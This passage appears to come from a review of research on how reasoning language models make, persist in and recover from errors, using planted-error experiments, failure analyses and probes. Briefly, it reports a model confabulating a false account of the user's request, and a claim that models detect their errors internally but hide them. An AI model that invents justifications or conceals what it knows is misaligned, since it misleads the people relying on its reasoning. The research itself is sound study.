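The proposed remedy, LeaP ("learning from peers"), has the model summarize each parallel trace at regular intervals, in up to 256 tokens, and a program then passes each trace summaries from a few of the others. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this narrowed the accuracy gap from 19.88 points to 7.81. Even when every trace began with the first 30% of the tokens from a failed attempt, LeaP raised accuracy from 28.75% to 41.88%. Traces that start badly can still continue in different ways, so a summary of one can provide evidence that another is wrong.

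The notes had more effect early on. In QwQ-32B, another reasoning model from Alibaba, 18% of exchanges at 8,000 tokens led a trace to change its approach, compared with 6% at 24,000. This fits the idea that recovery becomes less likely as a model builds on an error, though keeping the same approach after an exchange may sometimes have been correct.

### Altered results and invented reasons

Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, tested whether models accept flawed reasoning given to them. They took correct reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, altered digits in its results, and pasted it into the prompts of five reasoning models as "your previous thought". In one case they changed a single digit of the product 38,697,082 × 4,133,991. R1 redid the multiplication and correctly reached the two numbers for the final addition, 159,973,350,017,180 and 38,697,082. It then gave the altered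 product as their sum, although adding them correctly would have exposed the error.

Cui and colleagues scored each response from 0.5 (the model resisted the altered digit) to 1 (the model adopted it). On word problems, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1.00, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67 and its o3-mini scored 0.50. When the researchers made R1 begin its response by stating that its earlier thinking was wrong, its score fell to 0.50. Models do sometimes adopt the error, but six problems are too few to give a reliable rate. The prompt also presented R1's reasoning to most of these models as their own, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

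*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) gives a clearer example of rationalisation. The experimenters asked a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 for a haiku about a quark and injected the concept "antibiotic". Even with a warning about the true topic, the model falsely wrote that the user had switched from a quark to antibiotics, then wrote a haiku about antibiotics. In other runs it invented different stories that all led to the injected topic. This shows that a reasoning model can make up a justification for a false belief. But the belief was about the request, so the experiment does not show how the model would treat a false step in a proof.

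### Reasoning about the wrong question

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) ran a larger experiment with 15 open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They interrupted a model's successful trace and inserted part of the same model's reasoning about a different question. A model that continued from the inserted text would fail. Li and Goyal compared the models on questions that all 15 had solved in eight out of eight attempts, so their baseline accuracy on these questions was 100%.

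After the interruption, accuracy averaged 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in coding. Models differed widely, and the differences had little to do with general ability. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on the mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

Interruptions did the most damage at the very start of a trace. Li and Goyal found that this was because models usually open by restating the question, and an early interruption removes the restatement. The result therefore does not necessarily support the claim that early errors are the most harmful. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original trace, average recovery rose above 83.5% for 13 of the 15 models. The models seem to have relied on their own restatement even though the question was still in the prompt.

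The same paper reports that models make poor use of good reasoning. Li and Goyal gave ten of the models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning on mathematics questions that they could solve at most once in eight attempts. The models then solved 26.7% of these questions on average, but 18.6% of the beginnings already contained the answer. Models' weak recovery from planted errors therefore can't come only from a habit of following whatever reasoning they are given.

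Training strongly affected recovery. Small models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's traces recovered less often than those trained on traces from other teachers, even though all the traces were correct. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery by 15.3 to 28.9 points, while their benchmark scores rose by only 5.4 to 7.6. This supports the argument that rewarding final answers teaches recovery. Among the 15 released models, though, those trained with reinforcement learning had no consistent advantage.

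Even these 2026 results come from open models of modest size. As Tsui notes, most closed models do not let outsiders write the start of a response, so few experiments have planted errors in the reasoning of the leading systems.

### Errors in earlier answers

Sinha and colleagues found the strongest evidence against the persistence of early errors. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to add a new word's number to a running total each turn. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong and measured the models' accuracy at turn 100.

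Ordinary models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Using larger models did not help. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were nearly perfect after 100 turns with an error-free history, but got worse when the history contained errors. Neither prompting ordinary models to reason step by step nor asking them to verify their answers removed the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

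This seems to contradict the drops that Liao and colleagues measured in the same family of models, but the two experiments put the error in different places. Liao and colleagues put it in the trace the model was still writing, while in the running-sum test it was in a finished answer from an earlier turn, whose reasoning the software had removed. The model starts each turn with new reasoning, and Sinha and colleagues saw no references in it to earlier answers. Reasoning anew each turn may protect a model from mistakes that would mislead it within one long trace.

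The two studies also measure different things. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the latest update is right, even if the previous total was wrong, so a model could add correctly to a wrong total for 100 turns and get a perfect score. Their result shows that old errors do not cause new ones in reasoning models, but it does not show that the models repair old errors.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows that an error can persist without causing others and without the model defending it. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, processed a long series of records and numbered each one, making no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding 1 correctly from the false number and was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later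 message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

### Training on failed beginnings

If models recover poorly from errors because they seldom practice doing so, training can give them practice. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on a group of traces that all succeed or all fail. To get both successes and failures, they took one failed trace for each of 2,147 questions that the model got right in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. They cut each trace at a point from which the model succeeded about half the time and trained the model to continue from there. A version that needed less computation cut every trace at the halfway point.

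Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions. To measure recovery, Kim and colleagues gave each model the first 30% of one of its own failed traces on 131 questions, then did the same with successful traces.

| Training | No prefix (%) | Failed prefix (%) | Successful prefix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
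| None beyond the original model | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Ordinary, same questions | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| Failed prefixes, cut where success was about 50% | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| Failed prefixes, cut at the halfway point | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

Training on failed prefixes reduced the loss caused by a bad beginning from 12.0 points to 6.5 or 3.3, and the gain from a good beginning from 20.0 points to about 12. The trained models depend less on what they have already written, whether it is right or wrong, but this does not mean they are better at telling the two apart. Each model also started from its own failures, so part of the improvement could be because the trained models' failed traces begin with milder mistakes.

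## Studies of where failed solutions first go wrong

To study models' own mistakes instead of planted ones, researchers collect traces that ended in a wrong answer and look for where each one first went wrong. A program splits each trace into steps, normally at paragraph breaks. A second language model, the judge, reads the steps and marks the first serious error. The researchers then cut the trace off at chosen points and run rollouts from there.

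The last stage matters because a solution might have failed even without its first error. Suppose the model reaches 24 in 60% of fresh attempts at the divisibility problem, but in only 10% of attempts that continue from the line treating 48 as the least common multiple. That line then explains most of the failures. If the rates were 12% and 10%, the model would probably have failed without it.

### Thinking traps

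Chen and colleagues collected 6,000 traces from four open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, on 1,500 hard mathematics problems. They gave GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the right answer and used it to look for the earliest "thinking trap", a wrong assumption or leap that restricts the rest of the reasoning. In one geometry problem, for example, a model assumed without justification that the corners of a polygon all lay on one circle.

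The judge found traps in 89% of a sample of 484 failed traces. The share fell as models got larger, from 93% for the 4B model to 80% for the 120B one. Chen and colleagues then restarted failed traces from different points and counted how often the model reached the right answer.

| Restart point | 4B model (%) | 8B model (%) | 20B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the trap | 13.9 | 16.5 | 17.5 |
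| At a later self-check | 9.5 | 10.4 | 6.7 |
| At a random point | 4.7 | 7.3 | 4.3 |

A self-check here is a passage in which the model questions the trap or tries another approach. When the 20B model restarted from a self-check, with the trap still in the prefix, it succeeded less than half as often as it did without the trap. This is direct evidence that a model's own early mistakes can persist through attempts to check them. But more than 80% of restarts failed even without the trap, so many of these problems were probably near the limit of what the models could solve. The comparison with random points is also uneven, because cutting at the trap usually removes more of the failed text. Many traps come in the first fifth of the trace, while a random cut falls halfway through on average.

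Early traps were easier to escape than late ones, which counts against the idea that early errors are the hardest to undo. When the trap stayed in the prefix, 16% to 20% of continuations succeeded if it was in the first fifth of the trace, compared with 10% to 11% if it was in the last fifth. Chen and colleagues explain that an early trap leaves more room for correction, as the simple two-state model of errors and recovery also predicts.

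Their restart method, TAAR (trap-aware adaptive restart), uses a 4B model trained on 3,661 labelled traces to predict where the trap is and how likely the trace is to recover unaided. If the predicted chance of recovery is at least 60%, TAAR leaves the trace alone. Below that, it deletes the trap and everything after it, and the original model continues from there. At 10% or less, TAAR also makes the sampling more random or adds an instruction to rethink the problem from scratch. Chen and colleagues tested it on four sets of contest mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions.

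| Model | Average accuracy of four traces (%) | Trace chosen by a PRM (%) | TAAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.9 | 50.0 | 50.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 8B | 64.5 | 66.0 | 69.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.6 | 80.3 | 79.2 |

The gain was 4.6 points for the 8B model, but the 120B model did slightly worse with TAAR than without it. TAAR also used 31% more tokens than the four ordinary traces, and it was not compared with majority voting. The predictor often misplaces the trap, and it identified the exact segment for only 29% of the traps it detected. It detected traps in 99% of the 4B model's test traces but only 56% of the 120B model's.

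Restarting at every detected trap, without considering the chance of recovery, lowered the 20B model's average on four of the benchmarks from 71.5% to 69.1%, whereas the full method raised it to 73.9%. Many of the deleted traces must have been on course for a right answer, either because the trap was a false alarm or because the model would have recovered.

### First errors and GUARD

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors were even more concentrated near the start. The study used contest mathematics problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged the steps, and people checked its labels. Over 85% of the moves from a valid step to an invalid one came in the first 30% of the trace. In 43.5% of traces, only one step was invalid and the rest of the reasoning was consistent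 with it, as in the solution that uses 48. Failed traces were much longer than successful ones, and most of the extra length came after the error.

A step counted as invalid only if its error prevented a correct final answer. An error that the model later corrected would not count, so these labels cannot show how often the model corrects its errors.

Zhu and colleagues also sampled new continuations from the last valid step of each failed trace. For more than 20% of traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer. This test is lenient because a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. For most of the other traces, no continuation succeeded even though the prefix contained no marked error, so avoiding the first error might not have led to the right answer.

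Their method, GUARD, intervenes when the model becomes unusually uncertain about its next token at the start of a paragraph. The model then writes three continuations of 200 tokens. One proceeds normally, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest average uncertainty. Near the token limit, GUARD instead ends the reasoning if the model is about to write "Wait", so that the model has to answer.

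GUARD raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 36.2% to 45.0% for the 1.5B model, from 51.3% to 59.8% for a 7B model and from 61.8% to 71.3% for QwQ-32B. These gains are large, but every trace was limited to 10,000 tokens. On AIME 2024, the 7B model's ordinary traces averaged 8,400 tokens, so many of them probably reached the limit before giving an answer. Without the rule for ending late reasoning, GUARD scored 53.0% with the 7B model, only 1.7 points above the ordinary result. Removing any one of the three continuations lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.5 points, so the branching contributes, but much of the benefit seems to come from making the model answer before the limit, which is a different problem from an early error.

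### Errors that people can check directly

In some tasks, researchers can identify errors without relying on a judge's opinion. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, gave models a list of one-way connections between numbered points and asked for a route from one point to another. Anyone can check whether a connection exists by looking at the list. The researchers read 40 of DeepSeek-R1's failed traces by hand.

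In 20 of the traces, R1 wrongly concluded that no route existed. In 15 of these it had overlooked a necessary connection partway along the route, and in the other 5 it had overlooked one of the branches at the starting point. It then searched the remaining branch correctly, with each step consistent with the one before. In the other 20 traces, R1 gave an invalid route, and in 16 of these it had invented a connection. The pattern of one local mistake followed by consistent reasoning therefore does occur, at least on very large graphs where R1 almost always fails.

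Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini but could not inspect their reasoning, because OpenAI does not release it. Most leading companies withhold raw reasoning, so nearly all evidence about natural errors comes from open models. Results from these models may not apply to the strongest systems, since even among Chen and colleagues' four models, traps were less common in the larger ones.

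### Cliff tokens

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, searched for the exact token at which a solution starts to fail. They used seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and took one solution to each of 230 mathematics problems. After each token, they ran 64 rollouts to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. A cliff token is one at which this chance falls by more than

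0.1 + 1.645 × (standard error of the drop)

A fall from 0.60 to 0.35 counts, but one from 0.60 to 0.40 is too small. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had to add the distinct prime factors of 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote a second 7 instead of the 3, and most continuations from that point failed. The model answered 22 instead of 25.

To test whether cliff tokens matter, Ko and colleagues sampled new continuations of failed solutions from just before and just after the first cliff token. For Llama-3.1-8B on school word problems, 60% of continuations from before the token succeeded, compared with 23% from after it. They did not reuse the rollouts that had identified the token, so the difference is not simply a result of picking unlucky estimates.

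At least one of 64 continuations started before the first cliff token succeeded in every group of problems and models. The definition of a cliff token almost guarantees this, because the estimated chance of success before the drop must be at least 18%, and 64 attempts at 18% almost never all fail. This minimum also means that problems a model could hardly ever solve have no cliff tokens. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, failed all 30 AIME 2025 problems without producing one.

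Some cliff tokens also can't mark real drops in the chance of success. The seven models had given about 29% of their 709 cliff tokens a probability above 99%, and for Qwen3-8B the share was 48%. The chance of success before a token is the average over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If one token has 99% of the weight, writing it can lower the true chance by at most one percentage point. The much larger measured drops must come from random variation in the rollouts or from some inconsistency between runs.

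Of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff token, 32.4% still reached the right answer. False cliffs probably inflate this figure, but some recoveries are clear. In one AIME solution by Qwen3-4B, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. Neither drop coincided with the arithmetic error, a wrong value of 443. A solution can therefore become likely to fail at a different point from where a reader would mark the mistake.

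### What failed traces leave out

A trace with a wrong answer contains an uncorrected error almost by definition, unless it ran out of space. Chen and colleagues' 89%, like the tally of failures in *TuringSpace*, therefore does not measure how often models correct their errors. For example, a model might make a serious early error in 60 of 100 traces and correct it in 40 of those 60. The 20 traces with uncorrected early errors fail, and 5 others fail for other reasons. A study of the 25 failures would find an uncorrected early error in 80% of them, although the model corrected two-thirds of its early errors.

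Errors can also look early because failed traces are long. A mistake at step 5 of a 20-step solution is a quarter of the way through, but if the model keeps writing until step 100, the same mistake is in the first 5%. Zhu and colleagues found that traces do lengthen after errors, so their figure of 85% partly reflects how much text followed the error.

Looking only for the earliest error has a similar effect. The traces on which Chen and colleagues tested their predictor averaged about 56 segments. If every segment in a trace of that length had the same 5% chance of containing a trap, about 46% of earliest traps would still fall in the first fifth of the trace. Chen and colleagues observed 44.4%, which is about what one would expect if models were no more likely to fall into a trap at the start than later.

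Judges given the right answer also have the benefit of hindsight. Chen and colleagues instructed their judge to identify "exactly one trap", though it could return nothing if no step qualified. Two people reviewed 100 of its labels and agreed with 93%, but reviewing a proposed label is easier than finding the error yourself. In 406 of 4,680 usable traces, the judge reported a trap that the model never escaped, yet the final answer was right. In each case, either the label was wrong or the trap did not prevent the model from reaching the right answer. Chen and colleagues removed these traces from the training data.

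A step marked as the first error may also have been reasonable to try. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trained small models on puzzles in which two branches leave the starting point and only one leads to the target. The training solutions showed the successful branch without explaining the choice, and the models later chose wrong branches with high confidence. A judge who knows the route would mark the wrong branch as the first error, but the more serious mistake may be never going back to try the other one.

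### How often models recover naturally

Chen and colleagues' training data contain successful traces as well as failed ones. On 200 of their problems, three of the four models reached the right answer, so at most 200 traces on these problems can have failed. The judge found traps in 313 traces on these problems, so at least 113 of these (36%) must have ended in a right answer. These were the easier problems in the set, and some of the labels may be wrong.

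Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) measured recovery on a larger scale in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*. They compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models, 15 in all, on three text and three image benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged 15,282 traces. The recovery rate is the share of traces with at least one reasoning failure that still reached the right answer.

| Benchmark | Reasoning models (%) | Ordinary models (%) |
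|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8 | 17.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 11.1 | 24.5 |
| VisualPuzzles (visual puzzles) | 23.0 | 8.4 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9 | 47.5 |
| MMMU (academic knowledge with images) | 32.9 | 33.8 |

On text-only mathematics, reasoning models recovered more than twice as often as ordinary models, but they still did not recover from most failures. On LogiQA2, ordinary models recovered more often. Nyandwi and colleagues attribute their success there to shortcuts, which often work because quickly recognizing the type of argument helps on this test.

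These recovery rates overstate how often models notice a wrong step and undo it, because the failures include skipped steps, which may do no harm, and "lucky guesses", which by definition end in a right answer. The judge also saw the answer, and the rates do not separate early failures from late ones.

Other results suggest that some of the recovery is genuine. Among traces with a failure, accuracy was 39 percentage points higher when the model revised an earlier step. Nyandwi and colleagues also used the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to generate eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems. Among traces for the same problem, accuracy was 27 points higher when the model corrected itself, so differences in problem difficulty do not fully explain the link.

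A model can express doubt without correcting its error. When Nyandwi and colleagues instructed the same model to express doubt at every step, its recovery rate on MATH-500 fell from 57.1% to 46.2%. When they instructed it to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, use the right domain knowledge and notice missing information, the rate rose to 68.9%. The experiment shows that the recovery rate depends partly on instructions, but it doesn't show which behaviors helped, because the prompts changed several at once.

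### Right answers that models abandon

Some failed traces reach the right answer but end with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call this harmful overthinking. They stopped each trace at every line break, added text that forced the model to answer, and recorded whether the answer was right. They counted a trace as harmful overthinking if any of these forced answers was right but the final answer was wrong.

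| Model and test | Final answer right (%) | Right at some point but wrong at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4 | 20.3 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9 | 33.3 |

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. By these figures, between half and four-fifths of the failed traces had produced a right answer when the researchers made the model answer earlier, so an early mistake had not ruled out success in those traces from the start. A trap that came after the right answer could still have caused the failure. For Qwen3 on AIME 2025, the best stopping point came after an average of about 30 lines, while the full traces averaged 372 lines, so an error made after that point could still look early.

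Some of these right answers are lucky guesses. GPQA is multiple choice, and a model that switches between four options over more than a hundred lines is likely to pick the right one at some point. Guessing is much less likely to work on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but the contest has only 30 questions. In tests with images, harmful overthinking was more common on questions with free-form answers (24% of solved examples) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), so guessing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

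Caldarella and colleagues also had a judge model sort 4,842 cases from the image tests by type of error. Calculation mistakes were not the most common type for any model on any benchmark. Models more often misread the picture or changed their answer without a good reason. On a food web question, one model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, although its own explanation implied that herring would increase.

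Finding the best stopping point requires knowing the right answer, so a deployed model cannot stop there reliably. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping once the forced answer had stayed the same for several steps. With a wait of five steps, average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and with two steps it fell to 63.2%. A stable answer can be wrong, and the model would have corrected some of these wrong answers if it had kept reasoning.

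## Evidence from confidence scores and internal activity

Researchers need more than the text of a trace to tell whether a model is confident in a wrong answer or whether its later steps justify a decision it has already made. A model may write "48 must be right" after giving 24 almost the same probability, and a paragraph that seems to support an answer may have had no effect on it. Researchers therefore record token probabilities, ask models how sure they are, interrupt traces to force an answer, and read the models' internal activity.

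### Measuring confidence

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If token i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If a model gives 24 and 48 a probability of 0.5 each as the next token, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one of them 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is 0.06. Low entropy means that the next token is predictable, but the sentence can still be false. Entropy also rises when the model splits its probability between "So" and "Therefore", even when the mathematics is not in doubt.

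Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. It is calibrated if, for example, answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but the number doesn't help readers decide which answers to trust. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

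Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report an average stated confidence of 4.87 out of 5 for correct traces and 4.55 for wrong ones. The nine models they tested had accuracies of 33% to 76%, so confidence this high looks like overconfidence. Only one of the nine was a reasoning model.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models on four mathematics and science benchmarks. It compared right and wrong traces for the same problem, because otherwise a model that is less confident on hard problems would seem able to recognize its errors. Stated confidence barely helped to tell the right traces from the wrong ones, with AUCs ranging from 0.44 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

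Longer reasoning does not seem to improve this. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that five open reasoning models assigned to their preferred option on multiple-choice questions. This probability rose as the traces got longer, whether the option was right or wrong. Reasoning models are therefore often confident when wrong, but about as confident when right, so confidence is not a sign that a model is persisting in a mistake.

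### Uncertain at the error, confident afterwards

Zhu and colleagues' GUARD intervenes where token entropy is high, on the theory that errors often start there. But the text after an error can still sound certain. Suppose a model gives 48 a probability of 0.55 and 24 a probability of 0.45, and the sampling program picks 48. The next lines, which count two multiples of 48 and subtract 2, are then almost inevitable. Their low entropy shows that they follow from 48, but it isn't evidence that the model has become surer of 48, and the text doesn't record that the choice was close.

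In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) used entropy and four related signals to distinguish two types of failure. They trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of each trace and compared it with one that used the whole trace. If an early portion predicted failure better than the whole trace, they called the failures committed, meaning that the model had settled on a wrong path early. If the whole trace predicted failure best, they called the failures persistent uncertainty. Of 23 combinations of model and dataset, 14 showed committed failure and 9 showed persistent uncertainty.

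Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 combinations, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because 14 of the 20 had to hold by definition. Those 14 were labelled committed because an early portion of the trace beat the whole trace, which is also what the prediction said would happen. Of the nine persistent combinations, six followed the prediction and three were too close to call. The early portion's average advantage in the committed combinations was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and choosing the best of several portions would produce some advantage by chance. The labels apply to whole datasets, so they do not show which individual traces settled early.

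Using 15 attempts per question on GPQA, Thoria and colleagues found that agreement between attempts predicted failure much better than uncertainty within one trace (about 0.78 against 0.42). This held even for Gemma4-31B, a Google model whose failures they had classed as committed. The result goes against the prediction they were testing, that a model committed to a wrong answer would repeat it on other attempts and so make agreement misleading.

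### Finding where the answer stops changing

Forced early answering cuts a reasoning trace short and makes the model answer at once. Caldarella and colleagues used it to find correct answers that models later abandoned. Researchers can also repeat it after every sentence of a trace to see when the answer stops changing.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure how each sentence changes the probability of the final answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence that increases this probability the most. For example, if the probability after five successive sentences is 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.90 and 0.93, the boundary is the fourth sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH-500, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually emerged suddenly. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through GPT-OSS-20B's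 traces, depending on the benchmark, but only 13% to 23% of the way through those of a Gemma 4 model.

Scalena and colleagues tested which steps affect the answer. They changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's AIME 2025 traces by 1 to 5, then forced the model to answer again.

| Share of numbers altered | Same answer, altered before the boundary (%) | Same answer, altered after the boundary (%) |
|---|---|---|
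| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

The steps before the boundary clearly matter. Later steps matter less, though altering half the numbers in them still changed 28% of answers. However, Scalena and colleagues left the earlier steps intact when they altered the later ones, whereas they removed all the later steps when they altered the earlier ones. The experiment therefore does not show whether sound later steps could repair an early error.

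Models also switched answers before the boundary. In 41% of GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH-500 and 65% on GPQA, forced answering produced at least one confident answer that differed from the final one. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning had improved the output, so most of these changes were probably corrections. For the same reason, their results provide little evidence about traces that fail.

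The wording of a trace does not show where the boundary is: "wait" and "but" were about as common after it as before. Studies of the order in which a model plans, calculates and checks conflict on how wrong traces differ from right ones. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) found less variety in the wrong ones, while *TRACES* (2026) found more. Both found more repetition in the wrong ones.

Iwase and colleagues provide better evidence about wrong answers. They cut each trace after three-quarters of its tokens and had the model write the rest again. Right answers recurred 45% to 96% of the time across models and benchmarks, and wrong ones 14% to 62%. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, wrong answers changed more than half the time, so the first three-quarters of a failed trace usually did not determine its answer. However, many may have changed to another wrong answer, and the averages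 exclude problems that a model never solved, where errors may be more stable.

### Why settling early is not rationalisation

An answer can stop changing because the model has finished the calculation. In the divisibility problem, a forced answer would be 24 from the point where the model writes 16 + 12 − 4, or 26 if it writes 16 + 12 − 2. Anything the model writes next may be a real check that confirms the result, a repeat of the same mistake, or a defense of it. Forced answering gives the same result in all three cases. Evidence of rationalisation would have to show that the model settled on the answer before doing the reasoning that supposedly supports it, or that it kept the answer despite evidence against it.

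In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) had each model they tested answer every question 64 times without reasoning and then once with it. DeepSeek-R1's most common answer without reasoning was right on 3.3% of AIME 2024 questions, but its accuracy after reasoning was 76.7%. Its reasoning on these questions clearly did more than justify a first guess.

First guesses still affected the traces, which were 21% to 43% longer when the guess differed more from the final answer. Dang and colleagues also removed the question from the prompt once a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had reached its first answer. This shortened the remaining text by 31% to 54% with little or no loss of accuracy. They conclude that a conflict between the first guess and the reasoning leads to extra checking, which is close to the opposite of rationalisation.

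*The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, 2026) reports a pattern closer to rationalisation in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of its errors on multiple-choice questions, the model already ranked the wrong option first by the middle of the trace and kept it there. Compared with a blank, blurred or unrelated image, the real image supported the right option more strongly than the wrong one by the end of the trace, but the model still preferred the wrong option. This suggests that the written reasoning had outweighed the visual evidence. The study covered only wrong answers, so the 33.8% does not show that early settling is more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

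### Giving a wrong beginning to another model

If an early error persists because the model can't recognize it, a more capable model might correct it. Ballon and colleagues took partial reasoning traces from one model that led to a wrong answer when the model was forced to answer at that point, and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. The second model either answered immediately or continued the reasoning first. The ranges below cover different pairs of models on GPQA.

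| Share of the first model's trace | Right answer immediately (%) | Right answer after more reasoning (%) | Same wrong answer after more reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21–34 | 43–68 | 15–33 |
| 80% | 16–25 | 26–50 | 30–57 |

More reasoning helped considerably, so the later steps were often real corrections. The second model did worse with longer beginnings, which may be because recovery gets harder as a model builds on an error. But the questions that the first model still gets wrong after 80% of its trace are also probably harder than those it gets wrong after 20%. Two models may also choose the same wrong option independently, because multiple-choice questions often include a tempting one. Running the second model without the beginning would show how much harm the beginning did.

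### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, here usually to predict whether the final answer will be right. If a probe predicts failure before any error appears in the text, the activity contains information about the outcome, but the model may not use that information or be able to report it.

Yuan and colleagues used a probe of the internal activity of Qwen2.5-3B, which is not a reasoning model, to predict success from the first step. The probe's AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the words. They conclude that models detect their errors internally but hide them. A simpler explanation is that the probe partly detects hard problems. For the one reasoning model they tested, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen distilled from R1, the AUC was 0.69 after the first step and 0.85 for whole traces.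 But they found no reliable difference between right and wrong traces for the same problem, although only 14 problems had both. When used to choose among 12 attempts per problem by Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for majority voting.

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, also used the distilled 7B model but tried to predict even earlier whether a trace would finish within 10,000 tokens, not whether its answer would be right. At token 150, a probe on the best of 28 layers had an AUC of 0.608, and at token 50, a probe on another layer had an AUC of 0.615.

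An AUC of 0.608 means that, given one trace that finishes and one that doesn't, the probe ranks them correctly about 61% of the time. This figure may overstate the probe's accuracy, because Oladri and colleagues reversed any score below 0.5, so a useless probe would average above chance. The study used only 200 AIME problems, and the probe's advantage over simple text statistics was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). AIME problems generally get harder from problem 1 to problem 15, and Oladri and colleagues report a correlation of 0.431 between a problem's number and whether the trace finished. Given that correlation, ranking traces by problem number alone would give an AUC of about 0.75, much better than the probe's.

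The most thorough test is in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026). It used rollouts to sort wrong traces from two Qwen3 models (4B and 8B parameters) by whether the model could still have succeeded. In more than half of the traces, the model had almost no chance from the start. Some others remained recoverable throughout, and the rest became unrecoverable at a particular step. That step typically came 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model, which counts against the idea that early errors usually make a trace unrecoverable. However, the chance of success was usually already low just before that step, so an earlier error may have caused most of the decline. The test also counted a trace as still recoverable even if only one of eight rollouts succeeded.

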